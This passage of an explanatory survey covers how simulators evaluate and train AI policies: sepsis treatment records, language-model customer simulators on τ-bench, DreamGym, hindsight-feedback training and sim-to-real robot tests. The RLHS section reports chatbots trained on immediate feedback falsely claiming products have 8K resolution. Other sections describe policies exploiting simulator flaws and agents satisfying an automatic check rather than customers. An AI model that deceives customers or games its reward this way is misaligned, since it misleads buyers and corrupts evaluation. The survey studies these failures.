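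Reweighting the records doesn't solve this, and it can make an absurd policy look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so these patients' records don't match the policy and receive a weight close to zero. Most of the deaths are in those records, so the estimate leaves out the patients the policy would harm and overstates the policy's value. The method also requires the probability that a doctor would have chosen each treatment, which hospital records don't include.

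Critics raised these problems soon after the AI Clinician was published. Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in *Nature Medicine*, advised readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had access to the information that doctors used, and how many patients the estimate actually depended on. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, nonetheless used a public database of intensive-care records and reported a higher recovery rate for their algorithm than for doctors. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still considered evaluation a severe problem for the field and proposed a new estimator. Although a better estimator can reduce noise, it can't recover doctors' reasons for treatment if they weren't recorded.

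The claims could be right in some cases, because the records may contain enough about a patient's condition to make the comparison fair. A trial that randomly assigned patients to ordinary care or to care with the policy's advice could settle whether the claims are right, as long as doctors could reject dangerous recommendations.

### How much depends on the model

In November 2023, the FDA published guidance on judging simulations that support applications for medical devices. The FDA asks the company to state what question the model will help answer and exactly what role it will play. The company then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the decision rests on the simulation compared with other evidence and how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. If the risk is higher, the company needs stronger evidence that the model is credible, such as closer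 comparisons with experiments. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology but not models that learn purely from data, so a policy learned from sepsis records would need a different justification.

The FDA's earlier decision on the diabetes simulator fits this reasoning. The simulator could replace animal trials altogether, but the next step was a study in people under medical supervision, where doctors could stop a controller that behaved badly. Waymo's replays are similar in one respect, since an operator had already prevented the crash and the company went on to collect evidence from real driving. A sepsis policy put straight into use based on its estimated value would skip that intermediate step, and a wrong dose could kill a patient before anybody noticed a pattern.

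A patient digital twin is a model fitted to one person, which doctors could use to try out treatments before choosing one. It has to predict how that person would respond to a dose they haven't taken. This is a stricter requirement than the diabetes simulator has to meet, because its 300 virtual patients only have to resemble the population, so that a controller is run on a realistic variety of patients. Two models can fit one person's history equally well and still predict different responses to a new dose. In diabetes, a doctor can try a small change, watch the glucose readings for a few days and correct the twin. That is much harder in sepsis, where the patient's condition changes within hours and there may be no second chance to choose a treatment.

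## Can language models stand in for users and software environments?

Developers of language-model agents also need to know how people would respond to actions nobody has taken. A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps by exchanging messages with a user and calling software tools, for example to find an order and refund it. Its policy is the language model that chooses each message and tool call. Testing an agent on real customers is slow and can annoy them, and an agent practicing on a live website can do lasting damage by deleting something. Many developers therefore use a second language model to simulate how customers, tools or websites respond.

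### How the simulation works

To simulate a customer, a developer writes instructions saying, for example, that the customer wants to return an air purifier and doesn't remember the order number. Whenever the agent sends a message, the second model reads the instructions and the conversation so far and writes a reply. If *g* is the instructions, $h_t$ the history and $a_t$ the agent's latest action, the model draws the next observation from a distribution *q* that it learned mostly from text:

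$$o_{t+1}\sim q(\,\cdot\mid g,h_t,a_t).$$

The same formula applies to software. For a tool, *g* describes what the tool does and the format of its output, and $o_{t+1}$ is one such output. For a website, $o_{t+1}$ is the text of the next page. A program or another model scores the run when it ends, and a training algorithm can use that score as a reward.

The customer's goal and past orders are exogenous, but each message the customer sends depends on what the agent has just said, so history replay can't simulate the conversation. If a recorded customer answered "yes" when the old agent offered a refund, that answer can't be reused when a new agent asks for a postcode.

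Some simulations use a language model only to simulate the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of airline and retail customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, while ordinary code runs the database and tools. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

Other simulations invent the software's replies too. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that requests a customer's details from an airline's system. No such system exists, so the simulating model takes the reservation number from the earlier conversation and makes up a plausible address, date of birth and payment card. Keeping these replies consistent is difficult. If the agent changes the address and then requests the details again, the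 reply should contain the new address. A real database would return it automatically, but a language model has to work it out from the history every time.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, measured how well language models play the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, playing the customer from written instructions and then filling in a survey about the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent.

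The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the customers were people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator's errors can therefore raise or lower the success rate. They can also cancel out, for instance if a simulated customer is unusually cooperative but sometimes loses track of its assigned goal, so a realistic success rate doesn't prove that the simulated behaviour is realistic.

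To measure realism more broadly, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big).$$

The four *D* scores compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and asks questions, and reactions to errors. Each averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the value of a measure is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

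$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite word, compared with 49.0% of those from GPT-4o, which gives a score of about 48.

ECE stands for expected calibration error. To calculate ECE, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and found the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each group. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

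The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The researchers also compared the groups of participants with each other, which gave 92.7, a realistic upper limit.

| Score | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
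| Task outcomes, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o matched human task outcomes almost as well as one group of people matched another, although its messages read very differently from theirs. Someone who only wants to estimate a success rate might reasonably choose GPT-4o over DeepSeek-V3.1, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 has the higher index.

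The index also falls fairly little when a simulator inflates success rates. A simulator that raised the agent's success rate by 14 percentage points in every difficulty group would lose 14 points on one of the six scores, which is only about 2.3 points on the index. A benchmark's users would probably care much more about that error than about too many polite words. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately for this kind of reason.

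### Why simulated customers are easier

Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of those written by people and 1.0% of those written by GPT-4o. In one task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode in a sentence fragment, got an authentication error, tried again with a username, and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o supplied the details in full sentences and finished the same task in three.

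Differences like these matter because an agent that receives complete, well-organised information isn't tested on whether it can manage without it. Simulated customers also complained less. When the agent looked up the wrong reservation, one human participant just repeated that it was wrong, while the simulated customer, GPT-4o, apologised and suggested what to do next. GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents.

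The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the rest. The researchers counted words and phrases that suggest emotion, accusation or a change of plan, but they counted them in all of a customer's messages, not only in those that followed a mistake by the agent. So the counts show that people and simulators talk differently, but not exactly how each responds to a particular failure.

In their survey answers, customers simulated by GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher on average than people did, on a scale with only three steps. However, they were slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

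τ-bench's automatic check also disagreed with the participants. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Some of these disagreements are probably the customers' errors, since a participant couldn't see the database and might not notice that the agent had changed the wrong order. In other cases the agent may have solved the problem in a way that the check didn't allow for. An agent trained on this reward would learn to satisfy the check, which isn't the same as satisfying customers.

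The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new instructions told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table shows the share of messages with each feature, except for the last two rows:

| Measure | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
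|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness moved towards the human level, but uncertainty overshot it and emotion fell despite the request for frustration. The index fell partly because it is sensitive to small changes in rare behaviour. By the formula above, the drop in emotional messages from 13 to 7 in a thousand lowers that measure's score from 100 to 70. This doesn't explain the rise in calibration error, which concerns how often the agent succeeded. The test covered only one prompt on one model, and Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that prompting can't work.

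The human conversations were also partly artificial. Participants followed a script and had no money or holiday at stake. A customer owed a $400 refund might persist longer or get much angrier than a participant would. The researchers also used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-play or careless survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who behaved oddly, the remaining conversations would be tidier than real ones and the measured gap would be too small. Most participants spoke English as their main language. Each task had only three human conversations, so the averages are much more reliable than the results for individual tasks.

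### Which customers the simulator resembles

A simulator can be accurate for one group of people and wrong for another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. Each participant did four of the 18 tasks.

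Most groups had about 40 participants. The American groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Calibration error here is the average difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with a group and its success rate with simulated customers.

| Group | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
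| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They had selected participants by both race and dialect, so the study can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The figure for older AAVE speakers is less certain because that group had only 22 people. Success did not differ statistically significantly between countries.

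Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks. The agent never succeeded on these with simulated customers, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this difference would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted tasks by the same five runs they used as the simulated result, so some tasks landed in the 0% group partly by bad luck, and the agent would tend to succeed on them more often in any later test. For example, a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

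Conversations with people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. A team that relied on simulation might therefore work on the agent's tool-use errors when it should be helping the agent handle misunderstandings. Scores also varied with the simulator. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team could easily mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the agent.

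### Measuring the whole range of behaviour

A simulator can match real users on average but lack their variety. For example, if half of real users are curt and half are chatty, a simulator whose users are all moderately talkative may have the right average message length without resembling any real user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, starting with 5,000 real conversations in which people asked an AI assistant for help with coding or writing. A language model inferred what each person wanted, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in new conversations.

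The method compares the two collections in three steps:

1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers.
2. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical.

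People recognised the clusters as meaningful. When shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

The divergence between two sets of real conversations with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, it was 0.246 and 0.466. The model rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users and produced too many enthusiastic and grateful ones. Some of the gap may arise because the simulated users talked to a different assistant than the real users did, and people adapt to the answers they get.

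Mehri and colleagues then tried choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation. This can help when the simulators have opposite faults. In the earlier example, one simulator that is always curt and one that is always chatty would together give the right mixture. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still about eight times the difference between real users. The reduction for writing was smaller. Pairing two simulators that behaved alike did worse than using the better one alone.

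The lowest divergences for writing came from pairs that included UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users. Paired with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 0.401, only slightly lower than the 0.411 it scored alone. The test conversations came from the same public collection that UserLM-8b was trained on, so it may do less well with new users.

### Training on generated experience

A simulator that poorly estimates an agent's success rate may still be good enough to train the agent. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this argument for a system called DreamGym. They say the training environment doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as its responses are varied, informative and consistent with cause and effect.

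DreamGym uses a language model to simulate software. The researchers collected real records of agents at work, had a stronger model explain why each action led to the next state, and trained the simulator to produce both the explanation and the state. During use, the simulator also receives the task, the history so far and the most similar past examples. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It generates new tasks by varying those the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because an agent learns little from tasks it always completes or always fails.

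Chen and colleagues trained three small language models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. They then tested the agents in three original environments: WebShop, an imitation shopping site; ALFWorld, a text version of household chores; and WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. The table gives average success rates over the six combinations of model and algorithm:

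| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the original environment | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Simulated steps only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulated steps, then 5,000 original steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Simulation alone came close to original experience on WebShop, though it was behind in four of the six combinations. On ALFWorld it was behind in all six, by 2.1 to 8.8 points. The combined method did better on average in all three cases, with a sixteenth as many steps in the original environment during reinforcement learning. As with the robots that practised on real hardware after learning in simulation, a small amount of real experience helped a lot.

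The WebArena result needs more caution. The researchers could run only four servers for training in the original environment, had to reset them by hand, and found that the environment misjudged some tasks. The result therefore shows that simulation can help when the original environment is hard to use for training, but not that simulated websites are better for training than working ones. The success rates are also low. Of WebArena's 165 test tasks, agents solved an average of about 19 after simulated training and about 11 after training in the original environment. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% for agents trained only in DreamGym, but its table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.

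The method described as using "simulated steps only" also needed data from the original environments to train the simulator. For WebShop, the researchers used 3,600 recorded runs, or about 36,000 steps if each run has the usual ten. For WebArena, they included successful runs by the best agents on a public leaderboard, so the policy may have learned from those stronger agents through the simulator. The practical advantage is that developers can reuse recorded runs, which already exist for many systems, whereas reinforcement learning in the original environment needs new runs from every version of the policy.

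The explanations seem to matter, since success without them fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the simulation lemma, showing that a policy will improve in the original environment if its simulated gain exceeds penalties for simulator error and for the size of the policy change. Like the original lemma, this one depends on the simulator's largest error, but their direct check of the simulator was to have GPT-4o score 100 simulated runs for qualities such as consistency and factual accuracy.

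### Inventing an office

Li and colleagues went further and generated training data without running the software. They used GPT-5 and o4-mini to write complete new records from a small set of existing ones, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the new records. In a second stage, they trained the agent by reinforcement learning, using o4-mini to generate each tool's reply and to judge at the end whether the agent had succeeded.

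They tested the agents on τ²-bench, a corrected version of τ-bench, and on OfficeBench, whose tasks require several office applications. The figures for one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, show what each stage added, with GPT-5 included for comparison.

| Model and training | τ²-bench | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 14.7% | 19.2% |
| Trained on the existing records | 30.4% | 25.9% |
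| Trained on generated records | 40.1% | 42.6% |
| Generated records, then simulated practice | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 80.4% |

Generated records were clearly useful, but there were also far more of them than real ones. For office work, Li and colleagues expanded 76 existing records into 30,000. The comparison therefore shows that producing data in bulk is valuable, but not that a generated record is worth as much as a real one. The generated records also contained actions written by much stronger models, so the smaller model could improve by copying those actions even if the generated tool replies were poor. Simulated practice, which added 2.7 points on τ²-bench and 7.0 on OfficeBench, is a better test of the generated environment, although a stronger model did the scoring there too.

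After both stages, the agent completed 64.7% of office tasks that involved two applications but only 34.5% of those that involved three. GPT-5's success rate fell much less, from 84.3% to 76.4%. One possible reason is that all 76 of the original office records involved a single application, so the simulating models had no examples of applications working together. Suppose an agent extracts a date from an email, enters it in a spreadsheet and uses the spreadsheet to book a meeting. If the simulator doesn't keep the date consistent, the agent can learn the wrong lesson about all three steps. The smaller model may also just be worse at long tasks, and these scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

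The τ²-bench scores are also limited because GPT-4.1 played the customer in those tests. An agent trained on simulated customers may have learned to expect complete and polite answers, which another language model will often give. The experiments with people on τ-bench suggest that some of the improvement could disappear with real customers, who are more likely to send very short messages. Training for WebShop and OfficeBench doesn't carry this particular risk, because those benchmarks test an agent's use of software.

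### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Simulation can also change what developers ask people to judge. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the kind they prefer. People usually give this feedback right after the conversation. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, the shopper may rate the chatbot highly and discover the truth a week later, in which case training rewards the false claim.

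Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators the likely consequences first, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It works as follows:

1. The chatbot advises a customer, who buys one of the products or nothing.
2. A world model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the product has the feature they wanted.
3. An evaluator sees the outcome and says which of two such interactions was better.
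4. A standard algorithm trains the chatbot on these preferences.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. The chatbot had a table of each option's features that the customer could not see. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the consequences and gave the feedback. The researchers scored each purchase separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 900 when the cheapest suitable option cost 600 scored 0.67.

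During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but the purchase score fell. In the shopping task, the score ended below zero, meaning customers would have done better buying nothing. With simulated hindsight, both measures rose. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight admitted that none of the products did.

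Liang and colleagues then ran an online study with human participants. The chatbot trained with hindsight improved both participants' satisfaction and the objective value of their choices. This result is important because the main experiments had used the same language model as the customer, the evaluator and the source of the consequences, so a chatbot might have learned to suit only that model.

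The method depends on a simulator that can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes are less harmful than a customer's mistaken expectations, because the chatbot can change those expectations but not the simulator's prediction for a given purchase. Exaggerating a product's qualities therefore gains the chatbot nothing by itself.

For random mistakes, the argument works well. Suppose the simulator gets a product's suitability wrong with probability *p*, whatever the chatbot said. An unsuitable product should score −1, but its average simulated score is

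$$-1\times(1-p)+1\times p=2p-1.$$

This average stays below zero, the score for buying nothing, as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. With a 10% error rate, it is −0.8. Mistakes of this kind slow training, but they don't give the policy an incentive to mislead people.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the simulator always wrongly predicts that a particular television has 8K resolution, every sale of it earns a good rating. The chatbot can't change that prediction, but it can steer more customers to that television, and it may learn to describe the television falsely to do so. Policies also exploit simulator errors in other kinds of reinforcement learning, but here the chatbot does it by influencing the customer's decision.

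The argument also requires the simulator to predict consequences without relying on the chatbot's claims, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. Otherwise, a language model that reads a confident statement about 8K resolution might accept it and report that the customer was delighted with the picture, and training would again reward the false claim. A customer checking for a listed feature is also one of the easier consequences to simulate. A student who follows a chatbot's advice on courses may not know for years whether it was good, and a world model has much less information for predicting how that student's career will turn out.

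## How can a simulator be checked before a policy is released?

Checks on a simulator differ mainly in which policy the real system was responding to when the data was collected. Old records show only how it responded to earlier policies, so a live test is needed to see how it responds to the new one. Because live tests are the most expensive check and can put people or equipment at risk, a developer can first use the less expensive checks to reject bad simulators and bad policies.

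| Check | Real system responds to | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Matching recorded trajectories | Old policies | The simulator reproduces behaviour already on record |
| Backtest on a past deployment | A policy that was new at the time | The same method predicted an earlier change of policy |
| Shadow running | The current policy | The new policy handles live inputs sensibly |
| Paired tests | The new policy | Simulated results predict real ones in the situations tested |

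### Comparing the simulator with the past

To match trajectories, a developer feeds recorded actions into the simulator and compares its outputs with what really happened. The developer can reset the simulator to the recorded state at every step, or do so only at the start and then let it run freely. If the simulator overstates a shop's daily sales by one unit, resetting shows an error of one unit each day, while a free run shows simulated stock that is 30 units too low after 30 days. Resetting helps to locate an error, but the developer also needs the free run because it is closer to how a training algorithm uses the simulator.

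The result of a check can depend on which quantity is compared. In Amazon's ordering simulator, agreement on arrivals fell sharply without weekly resets, but Wang and colleagues found that agreement on inventory rose slightly, from an R² of 0.81 to 0.87.

How simulators rank can also depend on the measure. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, describe a learned simulator that generates video from a robot's actions. They compared 19 seconds of generated video with recordings, and their model beat four others on all seven measures. The runner-up was Dreamer4 on pixel error, UVA on a measure of how realistic single frames look, and Cosmos on a similar measure for moving video. None of these measures gives extra weight to the few pixels that show whether the gripper is holding a mug.

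A simulator that closely matches records from an old policy may still be inaccurate under a new one. For example, a simulator that assumes every order is delivered in full, as Amazon's first one did, can match every record of small orders and still be wrong about larger ones.

Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in Amazon's year-long randomised deployment. They simulated the new policy for every product, including those the old policy had managed, and the simulation matched reality better for the products under the new policy. They acknowledge that part of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the old policy had placed different orders for its products. A cleaner test would simulate each product under the policy that actually managed it. Even so, they sensibly conclude that a developer should measure fidelity under the policy that will use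 the simulator.

A backtest, like the two at Amazon, comes closer to this because it compares predictions made from earlier data with what happened after a real policy change. But two deployments cover only two policy changes, however many products they include, and the next policy may differ from its predecessor in another way. The developer also has to avoid adjusting the simulator after seeing the results, because trying 50 versions and reporting the one that fits best uses the past deployment as training data.

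### Running the policy in shadow

In a shadow run, the new policy receives live inputs and records what it would do, while the current policy stays in control. This helps find software faults, missing data and absurd actions at little risk. People can also count and examine the cases where the two policies disagree.

Shadow running can't show how the world would respond to the new policy's actions. If the current policy takes action $a_t$ and the new one proposes $a'_t$, the next state on record is

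$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t,\xi_t),$$

when the new policy would have produced $f(x_t,a'_t,\xi_t)$. A longer run doesn't fix this. The two states match when the policies choose the same action, but those are the steps on which replacing the old policy makes no immediate difference.

Even the proposed actions can be misleading. Suppose a shop sells 6 units a day, and its current policy tops up the stock to 10 every evening. A new policy would top it up to 16. In a shadow run, 4 units are left on the shelf each evening, so the new policy proposes an order of 12 every time, or 120 units over ten days. If it were in control, it would order 12 on the first evening and 6 on each of the next nine, when 10 units would be left, for a total of 66. The shadow total is nearly twice as high because the new policy's orders are never placed.

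Simulation can correct the total in this example because the shop knows how orders change its stock. Shadow running alone is enough to test a forecast of something the policy doesn't affect, such as demand. A shop that hasn't sold out can compare a demand forecast with the day's sales, whichever policy placed the order.

The shadow log can also help test the simulator's inputs. A developer can run the current policy in the simulator, record what the new policy proposes there, and compare those proposals with the ones it makes in the live shadow run, where they are not carried out. If a driving policy proposes hard braking at 1% of simulated moments but 5% of real ones, the simulated road scenes differ from real ones in some way that affects the policy.

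### Testing the same policies in both places

Someone has to run a new policy in the real world to see how the world responds to it. In a paired test, the same policy starts from the same situation in the simulator and in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that people should judge a simulator mainly by whether it predicts which policy will do better on a real robot, even if its images or physics are imperfect.

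Researchers trained nine navigation policies in a simulator called Habitat. They then tested the policies on a small wheeled robot, which had to drive around cardboard obstacles to reach given points in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They scanned three layouts of the room to make simulated copies. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times in the room and three times in the copy, for 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulator could do its half in under a minute.

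They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation. If policy *i* scores $x_i$ in reality and $y_i$ in simulation, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all policies, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one.

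With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it. Policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped on contact.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation between success in simulation and in reality from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

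These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room they used to measure the improvement. Removing the sliding has a physical justification, so it should help elsewhere. Removing all movement error is harder to justify, since real robots don't move exactly as commanded, and the researchers suggest that their model of this error was inaccurate. The measure is also sensitive to small defects in the copy. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation by 23%.

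Wang, Syed and colleagues ran a similar test of their video simulator with four kinds of policy on four tasks, including grasping a mug and threading a rope through clips. Each task had 20 matching starts. They report a strong positive correlation between simulated and real scores on every task, although the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the four.

This test was easier than the one in Habitat. The policies had learned from real demonstrations, so they could not have adapted to the simulator's mistakes as the wall-sliding policies had. The starting points came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. The comparison also included partly trained versions of each policy. Even a crude simulator can often separate a half-trained policy from a finished one, but separating two good candidates for release is harder.

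### Right order, wrong success rate

A high correlation doesn't mean that simulated success rates are right. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, describe a system that builds a simulated copy of a tabletop scene from one video. In one task, a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl. Three general-purpose robot models, each trained further on 50 real demonstrations, gave these success rates:

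| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.88, but a manager who took the simulated figures literally would reject two policies that succeeded every time in real trials. Rescaling the figures doesn't solve the problem, because the best-fitting straight line through these three points predicts a real success rate of 110% for π0.5.

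Ranawaka and colleagues also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which measures how costly the simulator's ordering mistakes are. For each policy, it takes all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, finds the largest real difference in score among them, and averages these differences over the *N* policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\Big(|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\,\mathbf 1[y_i<y_j]\ne\mathbf 1[x_i<x_j]\,\big]\Big).$$

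The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If three policies score 90%, 70% and 60% in reality but 50%, 55% and 30% in simulation, the simulator reverses the order of the first two, whose real scores differ by 20 points. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

The measure is zero for the dish-stacking task. The simulator scored π0 and π0.5 differently, but the measure adds no penalty for this because the two policies tied in reality. The simulator therefore ranked the weakest policy last, and a developer could have used it to drop that policy before testing the others.

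Three policies are not much evidence, though. A simulator that ordered them at random would put the weakest one last a third of the time, and would then also get an MMRV of zero. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation across three policies would be at least 0.88 about 16% of the time.

In another task, a high correlation rested on very few simulated successes. The robot had to open a bin, drop in a cup and close the lid. The three policies succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real runs and in 0%, 4% and 0% of simulated runs, which gives a correlation of 0.91. At the 25 runs per policy that the test procedure specifies, 4% is one success. If that run had failed, every simulated score would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

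Across seven tasks and up to five policies, the average correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports similar agreement without copying the real scenes one by one. Scores on its simulated picking tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real ones. The rank correlation, which uses each policy's rank instead of its score, was 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing tasks were less certain because there were fewer real tests.

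Developers can also raise the correlation by changing what they simulate. Ranawaka and colleagues started some simulated runs with part of the task already done, such as a drawer already open. For the three hardest tasks, this raised the average correlation with success on the full real task from 0.90 to 0.95. When the task was to put a marker in a drawer, the simulated success rates rose from 4%, 20% and 0% to 52%, 76% and 36%, close to the real rates of 48%, 60% and 32%. The match is partly a coincidence, because only the real robot had to open the drawer. Starting the simulation partway through a task can still help to rank policies, but it doesn't make the simulated success rates accurate.

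The most serious warning comes from the experiments on training. All the correlations in *SimFoundry* are for policies that had learned from real data. For three tasks, the researchers also trained π0 and π0.5 on simulated demonstrations alone. The marker task gave these results:

| Policy and training data | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 16% | 4% |
| π0, real | 4% | 48% |
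| π0.5, simulated | 60% | 20% |
| π0.5, real | 20% | 60% |

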